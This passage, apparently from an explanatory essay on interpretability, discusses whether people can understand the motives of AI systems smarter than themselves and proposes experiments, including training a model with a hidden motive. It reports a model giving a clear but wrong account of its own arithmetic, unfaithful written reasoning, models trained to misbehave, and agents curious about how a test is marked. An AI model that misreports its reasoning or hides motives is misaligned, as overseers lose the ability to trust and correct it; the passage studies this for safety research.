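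Respondents were more hopeful about 2043. The median respondent chose "even chance" when asked whether people could trust at least some leading systems to explain their actions accurately by then. The wording may explain part of the difference, since "at least some" systems is an easier standard than "typical" ones.

Chen's results fit the pessimistic answer for 2028. But the survey question covered only what users could learn from the AI's own explanations, not what a specialist could learn by looking inside the network, and the respondents answered before reasoning models or the Jacobian lens existed. A user in 2028 might have no reliable way to know why a model gave an answer, while its developer could find out with a few days' work.

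### Readers who are much further behind

In all these cases, the readers were close to the system's level or ahead of it in some important way. The grandmasters were among the best chess players alive. Anthropic's researchers already knew how to add, and METR's investigators had better judgement than the agents they used to read the transcripts. People studying a system much smarter than themselves would lose most of these advantages.

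People might still be able to understand a much smarter system's motives, even if nobody could follow its plans. The Hugging Face agents made complicated plans, but anyone who has sat an exam can understand wanting to know how it will be marked. A smarter system's motive could be just as simple. To discover it, people would need the system's written reasoning to be reasonably faithful, or a way of reading its network that still worked. The tools for reading networks have improved, but the written reasoning of at least one leading model has become less dependable, so it isn't clear whether motives are becoming easier or harder to discover.

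Researchers could study the effect of a larger gap now by repeating the AlphaZero experiment with weaker chess players, rated 1,200, 1,600, 2,000 and 2,400. A control group at each level would get the same amount of practice without AlphaZero's solutions. If the weaker players learned nearly as much from the solutions as grandmasters did, the size of the gap would matter less than Urban supposed. If the benefit disappeared a few hundred points below grandmaster level, people would have good reason to doubt that they could learn much from a mind far more capable than their own.

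One team could train a language model to have a hidden motive and ask other people to predict what it would do in unfamiliar situations. Some would see only its past behaviour, some would also see its chain of thought, and others would also see readouts from inside the network. Gurnee and colleagues have already done part of this. They applied the lens to two models that researchers had trained to misbehave, and found revealing words such as "bias" and "trick".

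The organisers should score the predictions and ignore how convincing the explanations seem, since Claude's explanation of how it added numbers was clear, plausible and wrong. They would need situations where the stated and real motives lead to different actions; otherwise a reader could believe a false explanation and still predict correctly. They should then repeat the test with each new generation of models, using readers of about the same ability. If access to the reasoning helped less as the models improved, that would support the view that greater intelligence makes a mind harder to read. If it kept helping, the result would apply most safely to models of the same design, and a company that switched to a design that writes down less of its reasoning would have to start the test again.
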